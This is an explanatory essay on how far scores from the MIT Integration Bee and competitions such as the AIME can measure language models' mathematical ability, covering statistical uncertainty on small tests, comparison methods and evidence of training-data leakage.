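Once several models get nearly everything right, a test can no longer rank them, which is called a ceiling effect. The maximum score on the Bee qualifier is 20 points, so a model that can barely solve every integral gets the same score as one that can also prove new theorems.

Epoch AI rated competition problems by difficulty and found that public models solved more than 95 percent of those rated 5 or below. GPT-5 solved more than 67 percent of those rated 6 to 7. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, the leading models have since saturated MathArena's easier final-answer contests, and MathArena still actively maintains only one part of its original collection, Project Euler, a website that keeps adding new problems. MathArena's organisers have moved towards proofs and questions taken from recent research papers, where GPT-5.5 scored 74 percent.

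Other groups test models on research mathematics. First Proof, which released results in June 2026, gave models research questions that were absent from their training data and had mathematicians grade the answers. Nature describes it as the first test to meet all these conditions. In May 2026, an OpenAI chatbot solved an 80-year-old problem posed by Paul Erdős. A calculus test with a one-minute limit can't show us anything more about a system that can solve such a problem.

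The Bee can still distinguish between weaker models, such as those in *LADDER*. Integrals are also still useful for comparing methods of training small models, because answers are easy to mark and improvement is easy to see. When models can all solve the questions, cost may be a more useful measure than the score. Belyy and colleagues estimated that one direct attempt at each of 100 hard integrals cost about $56 with GPT-5.5 Pro and less than $2 with DeepSeek V4. Mathematica took an average of a tenth of a second per integral on Abbasi's file.

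### Solving and understanding

Harder problems leave room for scores to rise, but they don't settle whether solving a problem shows understanding. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, addressed that question in a joint statement. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that the statement appeared shortly after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics.

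The medallists accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Tao (2026) published with an introduction, they object that AI companies treat such problems as a benchmark. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would spend years simplifying and teaching. The solution was valuable largely because of those ideas. The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and a rapid supply of true-or-false verdicts could damage the work of developing and explaining new ideas.

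The same reasoning applies more strongly to the Bee, because nobody needs the answer to question 20 in the way somebody may need to know whether a famous conjecture is true. A contestant's answer matters only for what it suggests about the contestant, and that inference relies on how people learn mathematics.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, objected that the medallists' view will not age well. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. Mathematicians came to accept computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, an argument of thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. In Nguyen's view, interpreting what an AI system produces may take many mathematicians,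 as human work sometimes does. That is a reasonable answer to the worry that AI proofs will be useless to people, but it doesn't settle how much the system that produced a proof understands. A high Bee score is even weaker evidence of understanding than a proof, since Mathematica can earn one too.

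## How far a score on twenty questions can be trusted

Even leaving aside the question of understanding, a qualifier score is an imprecise measure of how well a model integrates, because the test has only 20 questions. Each question is worth 5 percentage points, and the same model could easily have scored 10 points higher or lower on another 20 integrals of the same kind.

### The standard error

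Suppose a model has probability $p$ of solving an integral drawn at random from a large supply of Bee questions. It scores 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its average score per question is $p$. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is

$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p).$$

Variances of independent questions add up, so the total over $n$ questions has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing the total by $n$ turns it into a share and divides the variance by $n^2$. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the score an unlimited supply of similar questions would give:

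$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Researchers don't know the true $p$, so they use the measured score instead. For the 73 percent in *LADDER*, with $n=20$, the standard error is 9.9 points. About 95 percent of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, which gives a range of roughly 54 to 92 percent. That range runs from below the average contestant's score in 2025 to above 18 out of 20. Halving the standard error would take 80 questions, because it shrinks with the square root of $n$.

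The bell curve is a poor approximation for short tests, especially for high scores. For 18 out of 20, it gives a range that ends at 103 percent. For a perfect paper, it gives a standard error of zero, which would mean that the three contestants who scored 20 in 2025 could never miss an integral. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked such ranges on simulated tests with known success rates. With 100 questions, ranges meant to contain the true rate 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time, and with fewer questions they did so even less often. For 20 questions and a true rate of 90 percent, the figure works out at about 88 percent.

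One replacement they recommend is the Wilson interval, which contains every success rate $p$ within 1.96 standard errors of the measured score. The standard error is calculated from $p$ instead of from the score.

| Score | Bell-curve range | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 50–90% | 48–85% |
| 16 of 20 | 62–98% | 58–92% |
| 18 of 20 | 77–103% | 70–97% |
| 20 of 20 | 100–100% | 84–100% |

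Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating all success rates as equally likely and then updates on the results. For a score of 18 out of 20, it again runs from 70 to 97 percent.

In *LADDER*, OpenAI's model scored 16 out of 20, and the 7B model scored 18 after its extra training. The intervals for these two scores overlap from 70 to 92 percent. Even if both models had taken the test in the same way, the scores would be very weak evidence about which one integrates better.

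### Luck in the questions and luck in the answers

A model's score depends on which questions MIT happened to set, and also on chance in the model's own answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. Let $p_q$ be the model's chance of solving question $q$, and suppose it answers every question $K$ times. Its average on that question has variance $p_q(1-p_q)/K$. The chances $p_q$ themselves also vary from question to question. The variance of the whole score is

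$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\text{Var}(p_q)+\frac{\text{E}\big(p_q(1-p_q)\big)}{K}\right],$$

where E stands for the average over questions. With $K=1$ this is the same as $p(1-p)/n$. More runs shrink the second term but leave the first alone.

Imagine a model that always solves ten of the 20 integrals, solves five of them half the time and never solves the other five. Its expected score is 62.5 percent. The variance of $p_q$ is 0.172, and the average of $p_q(1-p_q)$ is 0.0625, which gives these errors in percentage points:

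| Runs | From the choice of questions | From chance in the answers | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 | 5.6 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 9.3 | 3.2 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 1.8 | 9.4 |
| Unlimited | 9.3 | 0 | 9.3 |

The squares of the two parts of the error add, so the total error is less than the sum of the parts. For this model, even unlimited runs would reduce the error by only about a seventh.

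The 73 percent in *LADDER* comes from three runs of the same 20 questions, and its standard error is somewhere between 5.7 and 9.9 points, probably nearer 9.9. The lower figure comes from putting $n=60$ into the formula, which gives a range of 62 to 85 percent. Miller warns against counting three answers to one integral as if they were answers to different integrals. Doing so would give the right standard error only if all 20 questions were equally hard for the model, and the Bee deliberately mixes easy and hard ones.

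Repeated runs help more when a model gets many questions right on some runs and wrong on others. In an example of Miller's, the chances $p_q$ of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Four runs then halve the variance of the score, and unlimited runs would cut it by two thirds. On a 20-question paper, the standard error would fall from 11.2 points to 7.9 with four runs, and no number of runs could bring it below 6.5.

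Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero, which takes less computation and makes the model give nearly the same answer every time. An integral that the model solved 60 percent of the time may become one it always solves, and one that it solved 40 percent of the time may become one it never solves. The randomness in the answers disappears, but the $p_q$ are further apart, so the first term in the formula grows. The average score can also change, and then the test measures a slightly different model.

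### Comparing two models

Two models that answer the same paper both benefit if it is an easy one. Much of the luck in the questions therefore cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If the scores have standard errors $\text{SE}_A$ and $\text{SE}_B$, and the correlation between the two models' results across questions is $r$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}.$$

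With two standard errors of 10 points, the difference has a standard error of 14.1 points if the models answered separate question sets. If they answered the same questions and $r$ is 0.5, it is 10 points, and the variance is half as large. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, which appears to be a slip, since the formula in the same paper gives a half.)

An even simpler method for single runs is to ignore every question that both models solved or both missed, because only the questions that one solved and the other missed can show which is better. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that solved any such question.

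On the 2025 qualifier, the 7B model ended up missing two integrals and OpenAI's model missed four, which is almost no evidence about which is better. If the 7B model's two misses were among the other model's four, only two questions separate them. Both favour the 7B model, but two coin tosses land the same way half the time. If the models had no misses in common, six questions separate them, split four to two, and six coin tosses split at least that unevenly 69 percent of the time.

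By the usual standard, a result is significant if luck alone would produce one as extreme less than 5 percent of the time. If only one of two models solved each of five questions, and it was the same model every time, the chance is 6 percent, which just fails. With six such questions, it is 3 percent. A model must therefore finish at least six questions, or 30 percentage points, ahead on single runs of one paper. The gap of seven or eight questions between GPT-4o and o1 is large enough, provided GPT-4o solved few integrals that o1 missed. The 7B model's rise from 50 to 73 percent, about five questions, would fall just short on single runs, though averaging three runs strengthens the evidence somewhat.

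Balunovic and colleagues compare models by a similar method that can use several answers per question. They pair up the two models' answers to the same problem, swap each pair with probability one half, and record the new difference in scores. They repeat this many times and check whether the real difference is unusually large compared with the recorded ones. One of their tests has 20 problems from Project Euler, and each model answered each one four times. GPT-5 scored 55 percent and o4-mini 44 percent, each plus or minus 10.9 points. The ranges overlap, but GPT-5 ranks significantly higher in the paired test. Because that test treats the four answers to a problem as separate evidence, the result is more reliable for those 20 problems than for new ones.

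### How many questions are enough

A researcher planning a test can turn the formula round and ask how many questions it needs. Miller's version is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the difference to detect and $V$ is the variance, for one question, of the difference between the two models' scores. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of noticing a real difference.

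If two models score near 50 percent on separate question sets, each contributes a variance of 0.25, so $V$ is 0.5 and detecting a 10-point difference requires an $n$ of about 390 questions in each set. That is about 20 years of qualifiers per model, and MIT has posted only 16. Scores near the top vary less, but detecting a difference between 80 and 90 percent still takes about 196 questions in each set.

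Comparing two models is much easier when both answer the same questions and the runs are repeated. The table uses the same assumptions as Miller's examples, which are that each model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, and that the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5.

| Design, for a 10-point difference near 50% | Questions needed | Years of qualifiers |
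|---|---|---|
| Separate question sets, one run | about 390 in each | 20 |
| Same questions, one run | about 330 | 16 |
| Same questions, ten runs | about 90 | 5 |
| Same questions, unlimited runs | about 65 | 3 |

Five recent qualifiers with ten runs on each would therefore be a sensible design for comparing two models, though it still could not reliably detect smaller differences. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, even if the models' answers don't vary between runs. Correcting the error in the variance reduces this to about 730.

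### Measurements on thirty questions

Nobody has published a study of how much a model's score on the Bee varies between runs. The closest evidence comes from the 30-question AIME. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small reasoning models on the 2024 AIME with 20 random seeds each. A seed is the number that sets a program's random choices, so a new seed produces a new set of answers. One question is worth 3.3 percentage points, and the same model's score varied by up to 15 points between seeds.

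The paper's text gives the standard deviation as 5 to 15 points. The upper end can't be right, because a score on 30 independently answered questions has a standard deviation of at most 9.1 points. The 15 is more likely the difference between a model's best and worst runs. In the paper's main results, which use ten seeds, most of the standard deviations on this AIME are between 3 and 7 points, and the largest is 8.9.

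Settings that many papers barely mention had effects of a similar size:

- Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved scores by up to 15 points.
- Changing top-p, a setting that restricts the model to its likelier next pieces of text, moved them by up to 8.
- Running the same model on different computer clusters moved them by up to 8.
- Switching the testing software took one model from 22.2 to 17.7 percent and left another unchanged. With only three seeds per score, the first gap could be luck.

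Repeating the test doesn't reveal this kind of error, because every run uses the same settings. Testing both models under the same conditions, with settings that suit each, guards against it.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published training methods under one set of conditions. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several competition tests. In the retest, Open-RS1 scored 28.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, against 28.7 for the model it started from. DeepScaleR, which had the same starting point, scored 37.0. It was also 8 points ahead on the 2025 AIME, which is stronger evidence than extra runs of the 2024 exam with different random seeds would have been, because the questions were new.

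MathArena's results for the 2025 AIME show how much a ranking can depend on luck. Balunovic and colleagues had four answers per question and gave each of 51 models a range of possible ranks, based on their paired test:

| Model | Score | 95% range | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | ±3.9 | 1–9 |
| Grok 4 | 90.8% | ±5.2 | 1–16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% | ±6.5 | 8–25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0% | ±8.2 | 25–33 |
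| s1.1-32B | 50.0% | ±8.9 | 35–43 |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | ±5.7 | 50 |

The test clearly separates GPT-5 from GPT-4o, but it can't establish which model is best. The score ranges are too narrow to use as forecasts for another AIME, because they are calculated as if the 120 answers were independent. If a model's four answers to each question always agreed, there would be only 30 independent results, and the range for s1.1-32B would double to about ±18 points.

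To check their method, Balunovic and colleagues collected 100 answers per problem from four models on the HMMT, divided them into 25 sets of four and found that the sets gave similar scores. Four runs therefore remove most of the random variation in a model's answers, but every set used the same problems, so the check doesn't measure how much a score depends on the choice of problems. Rankings from the AIME, the HMMT and a similar contest called CMIMC had correlations above 0.8. That is better evidence, but a high correlation is easy to reach when the models' scores range from 3 to 95 percent, and models next to each other in the ranking could still be in the wrong order.

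### Adding more questions

The most direct way to reduce the uncertainty is to pool several exams. When Balunovic and colleagues combined four contests with 130 problems in total, GPT-5's possible ranks narrowed from 1–9 to 1–4. But a combined score mixes different skills. A pool of Bee and AIME questions, for example, would measure some blend of integration and school competition mathematics.

Pooling several years of the Bee gives a much narrower interval than one qualifier can. Gregg's best setup solved 173 of 300 integrals, for a Wilson interval of 52 to 63 percent. Claude 3 Opus and low-temperature GPT-4o, with 145 and 141, are still practically tied. GPT-4o solved 141 at low temperature and 117 at its default setting, a gap just large enough to count as significant if one ignores that both setups were given the same integrals. But eleven setups make 55 comparisons, and at the 5 percent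 standard two or three of those would look significant even if all the setups were equally good.

Old exam papers have been online for longer, so a model is more likely to have trained on them. Writing variants of recent questions provides new ones, but related questions add little information. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this with GSM-Symbolic, a set of school word problems in which each template produces many versions with different details. A small model's scores on tests of 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each test had ten versions of each of ten templates.

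The usual correction multiplies the variance of the score by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of questions from each source and $\rho$ is the share of the variation between questions that comes from their source. Qiu estimated $\rho$ at 0.74 for the templates. With $m=10$, the variance is 7.7 times as large, so a score on 100 such problems is about as precise as a score on 13 unrelated ones.

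The questions in a qualifier are related, because one team writes them each year. If the 2025 team liked nested roots, a model that handles nested roots badly would look worse than it is. The formula $p(1-p)/n$ leaves out this effect, which can't be estimated from a single year's qualifier. Qiu demonstrates the problem using SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects. Statisticians often estimate such effects by resampling whole sources (here, projects), but when all 40 tasks in a test came from one project, the resulting interval never contained the model's true score.

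Qiu's solution is to estimate $\rho$ in advance from other models' results. For the Bee, Gregg's 300 marked integrals, broken down by year, would be a natural place to start.

### The examination as the whole target

All of this applies only if the 20 questions are meant to represent a larger supply. For judging whether a model would have qualified for the 2025 tournament, only the 2025 paper matters, so the choice of questions introduces no error. The contest itself works this way. A student with a 70 percent chance on each integral reaches 14 points only about 61 percent of the time, but MIT needs 16 finalists and does not consider how students would have done on another paper.

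On this view, the only remaining source of error is chance in the model's answers, and averaging over enough runs can make that error arbitrarily small. For the imaginary model with five uncertain integrals, it falls from 5.6 points with one run to 1.8 with ten. MathArena's ranges are too narrow for predicting results on a new AIME, but if anything too wide for the exam the models took.

The standard error for a fixed examination can be too small for conclusions about ability in general. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) collected 50 answers to each of 90 AIME and HMMT problems in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, a paper on merging the skills of several specialist models. Accuracy rose from 71.1 to 74.5 percent, with standard errors of 0.3 and 0.2 points. Those standard errors come only from repeating the evaluation, so they show how precisely accuracy was measured on these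 90 problems. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated answers do not create new independent problems. For new problems, the standard error of either score could be as large as 4.8 points, though comparing the scores problem by problem would reduce the error in their difference.

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian method that treats the examination as fixed. For each question, the method first assumes that every success rate is equally likely, then updates on the model's answers. It then averages over the questions. The models always come out in the same order as with plain averages, but the method adds a measure of uncertainty and a rule that models too close to separate share a rank. Hariri and colleagues ran 20 models 80 times each on four contests of 30 questions. On the 2025 AIME, the 20 models occupied only 11 ranks. In a simulation, separating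 two models with success rates of 60.8 and 62.1 percent took about 199 runs.

The method is unsuitable when there are only a few runs. One correct answer raises the estimated success rate on a question only from 1/2 to 2/3, and one wrong answer lowers it to 1/3. A model that solved 18 of 20 integrals in a single run would therefore have an estimated score of 63 percent. The interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend avoids this problem by estimating one success rate for all 20 questions together.

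### Weighting questions by difficulty

The Bee gives one point for every integral, whether it takes a glance or a page. Designers of school tests often use item response theory instead, which estimates a person's ability from which questions they solved. In the version used by Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, the chance that a model of ability $\theta$ solves a question is

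$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},$$

where $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The information a question gives about $\theta$ is $a^2P(1-P)$, which is largest when the model has an even chance. A question that it solves 95 percent of the time gives about a fifth as much. The method therefore picks each new question to suit the ability estimated so far.

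Hofmann and colleagues tested this method on six models at many points during training. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the method gave steadier scores than random selection with a fiftieth of the questions, and its scores better predicted how models would rank on a related test.

Estimating the difficulty of each question first required results from 102 other models. For the Bee, the largest published collection of language model results on the same integrals is Gregg's, with eleven setups, and a single qualifier offers few questions to choose from. The method also assumes that a question has the same difficulty for everybody. That may be roughly true of similar language models, but eight computer algebra systems failed to solve the integral with a denominator of degree 4036, which a contestant can solve in seconds.

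## Evidence that examination questions leak into training data

Using more questions and more runs reduces the effect of luck on a score, but it doesn't correct for leakage, because leaked answers nearly always raise the score. A model that has learned the answers to ten old qualifiers will do well on all ten, so pooling the results would give a precise but inflated score.

AI companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to infer leakage from a model's answers. How well this works depends partly on how the questions got into the training data.

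### How questions reach a model

MIT posts each qualifier online with its answers, and developers train models on huge collections of web pages. Some copies are even ready for training. At least one public file presents Bee integrals as requests to a chatbot, each paired with an answer, though with copying errors. For question 3 of the 2025 qualifier, the file gives $-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{4}\cos x$, whereas the official answer from MIT is $-\sqrt[3]{4}\cos x$. No sensible calculation leads to the first answer, so a model that gave it would very probably have trained on that file or a copy. (It would also lose the point, so leakage can occasionally lower a score.)

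Developers also deliberately train on old competition problems. NuminaMath, a public collection, has about 860,000 competition problems with solutions. *Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used problems derived from this collection to train models to resist misleading hints. Some of those problems might have come from the 2024 AIME, so the researchers also tested their models on the 2026 AIME and HMMT.

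The overlap can be nearly total. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026), a paper on passing work from one language model to another, starts with 135 AIME questions. It then removes those that also appear in DAPO, a public set of problems for reinforcement learning, or in a smaller validation set:

| AIME | Questions | Left after removing overlaps |
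|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 | 2 |
| 2023 | 30 | 4 |
| 2024 | 30 | 30 |
| 2025 | 30 | 30 |
| 2026, first paper only | 15 | 14 |

All 30 questions from the 2024 AIME remained, probably because researchers were using that exam as a test and kept it out of the training set.

A new question can also be a close copy of an old one. Twelve of the 60 questions in the Bee qualifiers of 2024, 2025 and 2026 use the number of the year in some way, and several would work with almost any other number. Here are four of them, from the official papers by MIT for 2024 and MIT for 2026 as well as the 2025 paper:

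| Question | Integral | Official answer | Answer with $n$ instead of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, no. 11 | $\int\csc^2x\,\tan^{2024}x\,dx$ | $\tan^{2023}x/2023$ | $\tan^{n-1}x/(n-1)$ |
| 2025, no. 9 | $\int_0^1x^{2024}(1-x^{2025})^{2025}dx$ | $1/(2025\cdot2026)$ | $1/(n(n+1))$ |
| 2026, no. 2 | $\int e^{2026e^x+x}dx$ | $e^{2026e^x}/2026$ | $e^{ne^x}/n$ |
| 2026, no. 4 | Absolute values nested 2026 deep, from $-1$ to 1 | 1013 | $n/2$ if $n$ is even, $(n+1)/2$ if odd |

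A model that has learned the answer to one of the first three questions for any year only has to change the number. In the fourth, the answer also depends on whether the year is odd or even, because for negative $x$ each extra layer switches the value of the nest between $-x$ and 0. A model that halved the year would answer 1013.5 in 2027, when the correct answer would be 1014.

Other copies share a method but hardly any text. In question 10 of the 2026 qualifier, the numerator equals the denominator, $2e^x+x^2+1$, minus the denominator's derivative. An earlier Bee question was

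$$\int\frac{\sin x}{2e^x+\cos x+\sin x}\,dx=\frac{x-\log(2e^x+\cos x+\sin x)}{2}.$$

There, the denominator minus its derivative is $2\sin x$, which is twice the numerator. Both questions also contain the same term, $2e^x$. Anyone who had worked through the earlier question would have had a considerable advantage in 2026.

A model with web access can look up answers during the test, whatever its training cutoff. MathArena tests models on questions from recent research papers, which contain the answers. *Beyond Benchmarks* explains that the organisers therefore give models no tools for these questions, even though people often let models search the web in practice. This kind of leak is the easiest to prevent, because the testers control web access.

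### Searching the training data

A developer can search its training data for the test questions. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI described removing all spaces and symbols from the questions and the training data, then checking whether any of three randomly chosen 50-character strings from each question appeared in the data. It used the whole question if it was shorter than 50 characters.

This suits a word problem of several sentences much better than an integral. Question 15 of the 2025 qualifier is

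$$\int_0^1\sqrt{x(1-x)}\,dx .$$

Removing the spaces and symbols from an integral typed in LaTeX, the usual notation for typing mathematics, leaves something like "int01sqrtx1xdx". That string has only 14 characters, and the same integral with a plus sign instead of the minus sign leaves an identical string. The search could therefore match a different question. It could also miss a real copy, because people can type the same integral in many ways and might name the variable $t$.

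In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama checked twice for test questions among the practice variants. In the experiment with the small Llama model, they found five exact matches between the roughly 5,000 variants and the 100 test questions. Even if the matches involved five different questions and the model solved them only because of the overlap, its score of 82 percent would fall by just five points. For the Bee, they checked that none of the 2025 questions were among the 9,000 variants of older ones. But an exact search would not find a variant that differed from a 2025 question only in a number.

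Finding an overlap doesn't show how much it raised a score. In *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer*, a 35-billion-parameter model scored 73 and 72 percent on the AIMEs of 2022 and 2023, which overlap almost completely with the DAPO set. It scored 81, 70 and 78 percent on the exams from the three later years. If the model trained on that set, as seems likely, any benefit was small enough for ordinary differences in difficulty between years to hide it.

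### Asking a model to finish the question

Outsiders can't search a company's training data, but they can check whether a model has memorised a question. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the beginning of a question and let them continue. One question, from a popular set of 500 competition problems called MATH-500, asks how many whole numbers $n$ above 1 make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power. The researchers supplied only the first 40 percent, which doesn't mention $2^{24}$ or powers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, made up a different question.

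The table shows how often these two models and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, reproduced the rest of a question exactly after receiving its first 60 percent:

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
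| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, between the two AIMEs. Given the first three fifths of each question, the Qwen mathematics model reproduced the rest of six questions from the earlier exam and none from the later one. The numbers are small, but a model is very unlikely to reproduce the last two fifths of even one question by chance, so this is much stronger evidence of leakage than a difference of six correct answers between the exams would be.

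The mathematics model also answered 53.6 percent of MATH-500 questions correctly when given only 60 percent of each question, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a set released after both models, the mathematics model answered 2 percent correctly and Llama 1 percent.

A model's ability to complete a truncated question is evidence of leakage only if the question is cut early enough. When Wu and colleagues left out only the last fifth of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the 30 questions from the 2025 AIME, which it can't have trained on, and Llama completed three. AIME questions often end with a stock request, such as to add the numerator and denominator of a fraction, so a model can guess the last few words.

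A model's failure to complete a question is much weaker evidence that the question is absent from its training data. MinervaMath dates from 2022, so developers could easily have included it in the training data, yet each Qwen model completed only one of its 272 questions. The questions may have been absent from the data, or may have appeared too rarely for the models to memorise them. A model may also have learned how to solve a question without learning its exact wording.

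This test would work badly on single Bee integrals because they are so short that a model might guess the missing part. A better version might show a model six questions from a qualifier and ask for the seventh. On the 2026 qualifier, the integral of $2^{\log x}/x^2$ comes right after that of $\sqrt{1+\cosh x}$, and nothing about the earlier integral hints at the later one. A model that could continue the list would almost certainly have trained on it.

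Wu and colleagues also argue that leakage can mislead researchers about which training methods work. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning but rewarded its answers at random. Such rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet the model's MATH-500 score rose noticeably, while Llama's did not. Wu and colleagues concluded that Qwen had already memorised many of the answers and that the training only made it more likely to produce them.

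To test this, they generated random arithmetic expressions that could not have been in anyone's training data. On these, Qwen improved steadily only when the rewards were correct. This supports their explanation but doesn't fully establish it, because long decimal calculations differ from competition problems, and random rewards might fail on them for some other reason. The completed questions are more direct evidence of leakage.

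Much of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 was due to how the questions were formatted. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did badly when the researchers put each question into the standard chat format, but without that format it scored about as well as it did after training. An experiment can therefore seem to teach a model mathematics when it has mostly taught the model to handle a format.

### Scores on old and new contests

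The third approach is to compare a model's scores on contests from before and after its training cutoff. One year's paper may be easier than the next, so Balunovic and colleagues used human results to adjust for difficulty when they compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIMEs.

Suppose the cutoff for the top tenth of students was 45 percent in 2024 and 40 percent in 2025. A model that scored 40 percent on the 2025 paper should then score about 45 percent on the 2024 paper. If it scored 60 percent instead, leakage would be one possible explanation for the extra 15 points.

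Many models scored higher on the 2024 AIME than this method predicts, often by 10 to 20 points. The outlier was Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, which scored 33 percent on the 2025 AIME and exceeded its expected 2024 score by "about 40%". Alibaba reported in its announcement that the model scored 50 percent on the AIME, so the 40% is probably a relative difference from an expected score of about 36 percent, not a difference of 40 points.

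The method assumes that an exam that is easier for people is easier for models by a similar amount, which may not hold because models and people have different strengths. Across MathArena's final-answer contests, the models averaged 69 percent on number theory but only 49 percent on combinatorics, which covers counting problems. If the 2024 AIME had six more number theory questions than the 2025 one and six fewer on combinatorics, the models' average score would be only about 4 points higher, even though that is a large change for a test of 30 questions. Differences in subject matter are therefore unlikely to explain a gap of 10 to 20 points by themselves.

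The number of models above the expected line is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same 60 questions. If a few of the 2024 questions suited language models, nearly every model would benefit. Better evidence comes from the HMMT, where the difference between 2024 and 2025 was much smaller. Balunovic and colleagues suggest that the HMMT is less famous and so less likely to be in training data. Developers also use it less often as a test, so they have had less reason to choose settings that do well on it. Choosing settings this way is also a kind of contamination, and the comparison can't separate its effect from that of leaked questions.

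Leakage doesn't account for most of what the stronger models could do. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini came out in January 2025, before that year's AIME in February. DeepSeek-R1 scored 70 percent on it and o3-mini, at its highest setting, scored 87 percent, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o. On this evidence, scores on the 2024 AIME overstated the ability of many models, though those models were still good at such problems.

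Even a brand-new contest isn't completely safe. Balunovic and colleagues used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web, to look for older versions of the 2025 questions. They found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME questions and one of the 30 HMMT questions, in spite of the organisers' efforts to set original problems. The first AIME question asks for which number bases $b$ above 9 the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base $b$ these are $b+7$ and $9b+7$, and someone on the website Quora had already asked when the first divides the second. The solution is short:

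$$9(b+7)-(9b+7)=56,$$

so $b+7$ must divide 56, which leaves $b=21$ and $b=49$. Another question was about a trapezoid drawn around a circle, and a tutoring website had a similar problem with a different area and radius.

Balunovic and colleagues report that the copies were mostly of easier questions and did not affect the overall results. That seems right for strong models, which would probably have solved those questions anyway. A weak model could gain more, in theory up to 27 points if it solved all eight only because of the copies.

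MathArena tests models within hours or days of a contest. A company could in principle update a model in that time, but training normally takes much longer. On their leaderboard, the organisers mark any model released after the contest. This matters for GPT-5, for example, which scored 95 percent on the 2025 AIME when tested six months after the contest.

The 2026 results make it even less plausible that leakage explains high scores in general. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, average performance across the platform's tests rose from 45 percent to 84 percent in the year to May 2026. The tests included the AIME and HMMT of February 2026 and 103 questions based on research papers from January to April. The organisers used a language model to discard research questions that earlier work had answered, then checked the rest themselves.

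Leakage of AIME questions hardly matters any more for the strongest models. Vals AI's *AIME* (2026), a results page from a company that tests models, lists a score of 98 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so a model at that level could gain at most two percentage points from leaked answers. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. Small models could gain far more, and most published experiments with the Bee used small or older models.

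### The 2025 qualifier

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released the 7B model that *LADDER* started from, and MIT held the 2025 qualifier the next day. A downloadable model doesn't change after release, so this one can't have been trained on the 2025 questions before Simonds and Yoshiyama began their own training. They used variants of questions from the 2010 to 2024 qualifiers.

DeepSeek's model may well have memorised some older Bee qualifiers before *LADDER*'s training began. It was made from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same model that completed more than half of the MATH-500 questions. Memorising old qualifiers wouldn't directly supply answers for 2025, but it would help because the same forms of question recur.

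The rise from 50 to 73 percent therefore can't come from memorised answers to the 2025 questions, although close copies of those questions may have helped. Some of the rise could come from better formatting, as with Qwen on MATH-500. *LADDER*'s training rewarded the model for putting its answer in the right format, and the paper doesn't separate wrong answers from correct ones in the wrong format.

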